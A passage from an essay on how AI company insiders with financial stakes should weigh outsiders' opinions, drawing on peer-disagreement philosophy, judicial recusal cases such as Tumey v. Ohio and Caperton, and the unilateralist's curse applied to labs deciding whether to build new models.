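An insider who has come down to 60 percent may meet an outsider who says 30. According to Elga, if the insider considers him as reliable as herself, she should give both opinions equal weight and move to 45. If she treats him as a "guru", she should defer to him completely. That doesn't always mean copying his opinion, because Elga's rule is roughly to believe what he would believe if he also had her extra evidence.

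This partly answers the objection that outsiders lack information. An insider who knows of ten near misses should ask what a disinterested person would think after hearing about all ten. She may guess wrong, since she will tend to imagine that any sensible person would agree with her. In METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, outsiders saw the internal evidence themselves, so nobody had to guess what they would think. When a company can show outsiders the evidence, its staff have little excuse for guessing.

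In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that when a person conscientiously judges that someone else is more likely to reach the truth than she is, she should let that person's belief replace her own reasons, instead of adding it to them. Suppose an outsider answers 75 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and an insider answers 60 percent, with independent errors. They disagree on 45 percent of the questions, and the outsider is right about two thirds of those. If the insider always follows him, she gets 75 percent right. If she overrules him in half of their disagreements, and chooses which ones no better than chance, she gets 67.5 percent.

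Some insiders would see this deference as refusing to think for themselves. Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, argues that "intellectual autonomy" is at best a misleading name for the skill of balancing testimony against one's own thinking. But an insider who completely replaces her judgment with an authority's wastes information. When the two people in the example agree, they are right 82 percent of the time, and nobody would learn that they agreed if the insider had stopped forming opinions. She also couldn't notice if her authority said something absurd.

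Zagzebski's condition is also easier to meet for some parts of the insider's belief than for others. She knows her company's safety work much better than she knows the race, so she can adopt a good outsider's view of the race and combine it with her own view of the safety work. She could then reach a conclusion that neither of them held before.

### When the outsiders disagree

On the equal weight view, disagreement among outsiders gives an insider a reason to be unsure, but no reason to return to her original opinion. Insiders sometimes cite that disagreement as if it left everyone free to keep their own view. Suppose an insider has corrected her confidence that the company lowers the risk from 80 percent to 60, and five outsiders put theirs at 20, 30, 50, 60 and 80 percent. The outsiders' average is 48 percent, and counting her corrected figure as a sixth opinion raises it only to 50.

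Elga denies that his view forces people to suspend judgment about everything their well-informed friends dispute. He describes two friends at opposite ends of politics who disagree about abortion. Each thinks the other is wrong about so many related questions that she doesn't consider her friend equally reliable on this one. An insider might say the same of a critic who she thinks is also wrong about China, rival companies and how soon dangerous systems will arrive. But if her views on those subjects came from the same colleagues as her belief that her work reduces risk, they are open to the same doubt, and by Christensen's standard she can't use them to judge the critic less reliable.

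An insider who defers has to choose whom to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between two experts who contradict each other: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with each, what others say about their competence, their interests and biases, and their past records. Having no stake is therefore one qualification among several. Goldman thinks a novice may prefer the unbiased expert when one is clearly biased, the other isn't, and she has no other basis for choosing. Critics who tell insiders to defer to anyone without shares apply this rule even when insiders have other grounds for choosing.

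The other four kinds of evidence are less useful here than in most fields. Nobody has a record of correct judgments about whether an AI company lowers the risk, though such a record may be the best guide. Counting an expert's supporters can mislead, because a guru's followers add nothing to his credibility if they believe whatever he believes. Goldman thinks a novice can learn something from a debate in which one expert rebuts every point and the other can't, though a skilled debater may look better informed without being so.

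An insider is also not a novice, which makes it harder in one respect to choose whom to defer to. Goldman sets aside the case of experts judging other experts, which Philip Kitcher had studied. Experts judge each other partly by checking each other's claims against their own opinions. An insider who does this will tend to rate the outsiders who think her company does good as the most competent. Suppose there are ten credible outsiders, and each independently has only a 20 percent chance of agreeing with her. The chance that at least one agrees is 89 percent, so she can usually find an outside expert to defer to without changing her mind.

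She could prevent this by naming the outsider before she knows his opinion. Or she and a critic of the company could each name one person and let those two choose a third, as the parties to an arbitration often do. Neither method would produce an unbiased judge. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts are susceptible to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and many outsiders have stakes of their own. But an outsider's bias is a reason to adjust his opinion, and it doesn't make hers more reliable. If his stake pushed his estimate as far in one direction as her shares pushed hers in the other, the two biases would cancel out in the average.

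### Letting someone else decide

Courts can disqualify a judge without proof that he was biased. During Prohibition, the mayor of an Ohio village tried a man named Ed Tumey for possessing alcohol, convicted him and fined him $100. The mayor earned $12 in costs that he would not have received if he had acquitted Tumey. In Tumey v. Ohio (1927), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction without deciding whether the money had affected the verdict. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that a trial is unfair if it offers the average judge a possible temptation "not to hold the balance nice, clear and true". He rejected the defence that people of the highest honour could do the job without injustice. An AI insider makes the same defence when she says that she would never let money sway her.

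The court applied the same idea to a less direct stake in Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co. (2009). A West Virginia jury had ordered Massey to pay $50 million. Before the appeal, the company's chief executive spent about $3 million to help elect Brent Benjamin to the state's highest court. Benjamin refused to step aside and joined a three-to-two majority that threw out the award.

The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Benjamin should have withdrawn. The majority asked whether the risk of bias was objectively too high, partly because a judge's actual motives are hard to determine. It didn't question his sincere belief that he was impartial. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, listed 40 questions about when the risk would be too high. When the state court reheard the case without Benjamin, it ruled for Massey again, but the losing side had less reason to distrust the result.

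By this standard, a founder with almost $20 billion in Anthropic shares shouldn't make the final decision on whether Anthropic trains its next model, however honest he is. He could accept that and still be 80 or even 99 percent confident that his company lowers the risk. Dario Amodei has called for the government to have the power to block releases, and he still seems to trust his own judgment.

Courts can apply such a strict rule because a judge is easy to replace. Another judge can read the same record, hear both sides and apply the same law. Some decisions at an AI company could also be handed to someone else. Whether a model is safe enough to release depends largely on test results, incident reports and a description of the safeguards, all of which the company could share. The question of whether the company should exist at all is harder to hand over, because much of the answer depends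 on what rivals would have done without it, and that isn't recorded anywhere. An employee also has to decide for herself whether to quit.

When every available judge has the same stake in a case, the rule of necessity lets one of them hear it anyway. In United States v. Will (1980), the Supreme Court ruled on the pay of federal judges, including its own members, because no federal judge was free of the conflict. AI insiders could claim a similar necessity by arguing that only they know enough to decide. That claim is fair when they can't pass their knowledge on, but weak when outsiders lack it only because the company won't show them the record.

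Another difference is that a judge who steps aside is usually replaced by someone with no stake in the case, while a conscientious evaluator may be replaced by a colleague who holds as many shares and worries less. An insider who withdraws alone can therefore make the decision worse. She does better to press the company to give the decision to someone without shares, and to keep doing her job until it does.

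Even a good replacement may not make more accurate decisions. In the earlier example of a company that raised or lowered the risk by 5 points, the insider missed 16 percent of harmful companies and almost never judged a helpful one harmful, while the outsider made each mistake 11 percent of the time. If harmful and helpful companies are equally common, the outsider decides better only when letting a harmful company continue is more than about twice as bad as stopping a helpful one.

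The two mistakes are equally bad if only risk counts, since each leaves the world 5 points more dangerous than it had to be. Someone who prefers the outsider needs a further reason. She might say that imposing a danger on people who never agreed to it is worse than failing to protect them from someone else's. Criminal courts make a similar choice when they accept that some guilty people will go free so that fewer innocent people go to prison. She might also say that a company stopped by mistake can start again, but the delay could be fatal too if the company's safety work was as valuable as it claims.

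### When several people can act alone

A group can reach a bad decision even if nobody in it has a stake in the outcome. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe how in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, the action happens if the most optimistic of them thinks it is a good idea.

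Suppose five companies can each build a new kind of model, and the risk of catastrophe rises by 2 points if any of them does. Each makes its own unbiased estimate of the effect, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and builds the model if it estimates that doing so would lower the risk. Each company then has a 31 percent chance of mistakenly building the model. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one builds it is 84 percent. If shares and ambition also bias every estimate by 2 points in favour of building, that chance rises to 97 percent.

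Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest several remedies. The five companies could pool their evidence before anyone acts. They could agree to abide by a vote, and if their estimates were unbiased, a majority would approve the model only 17 percent of the time. Or each could correct for the curse on its own, by remembering that whoever most wants to go ahead has probably overestimated the benefit. To bring the chance that anyone builds the model back down to 31 percent, each company would have to refuse unless it expected the model to lower the risk by at least 3.9 points.

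None of these remedies requires a disinterested outsider. An executive who joins her rivals in a vote and defers to the majority benefits even though they all have stakes of their own, because their random errors partly cancel. The vote does much less to correct a bias they share. With the 2-point bias, each company would be as likely to approve the model as to reject it, and so would the majority.

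An executive could object that the race has already started. If four rivals have built the model, her refusal prevents nothing, so she only needs to ask what her own company would add. This is a good answer for a company that is catching up but a much weaker one for a company that is ahead, because the leader decides whether to build each new generation of models before anyone else can. Anthropic was in that position when it trained Mythos several months before its competitors had anything similar.

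The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block an action, because the most pessimistic person then decides. If the model would lower the risk by 2 points and each of five evaluators had a veto, the chance that at least one would wrongly block it would be 84 percent. An insider willing to let outsiders decide therefore has good reason to ask for a panel that votes.
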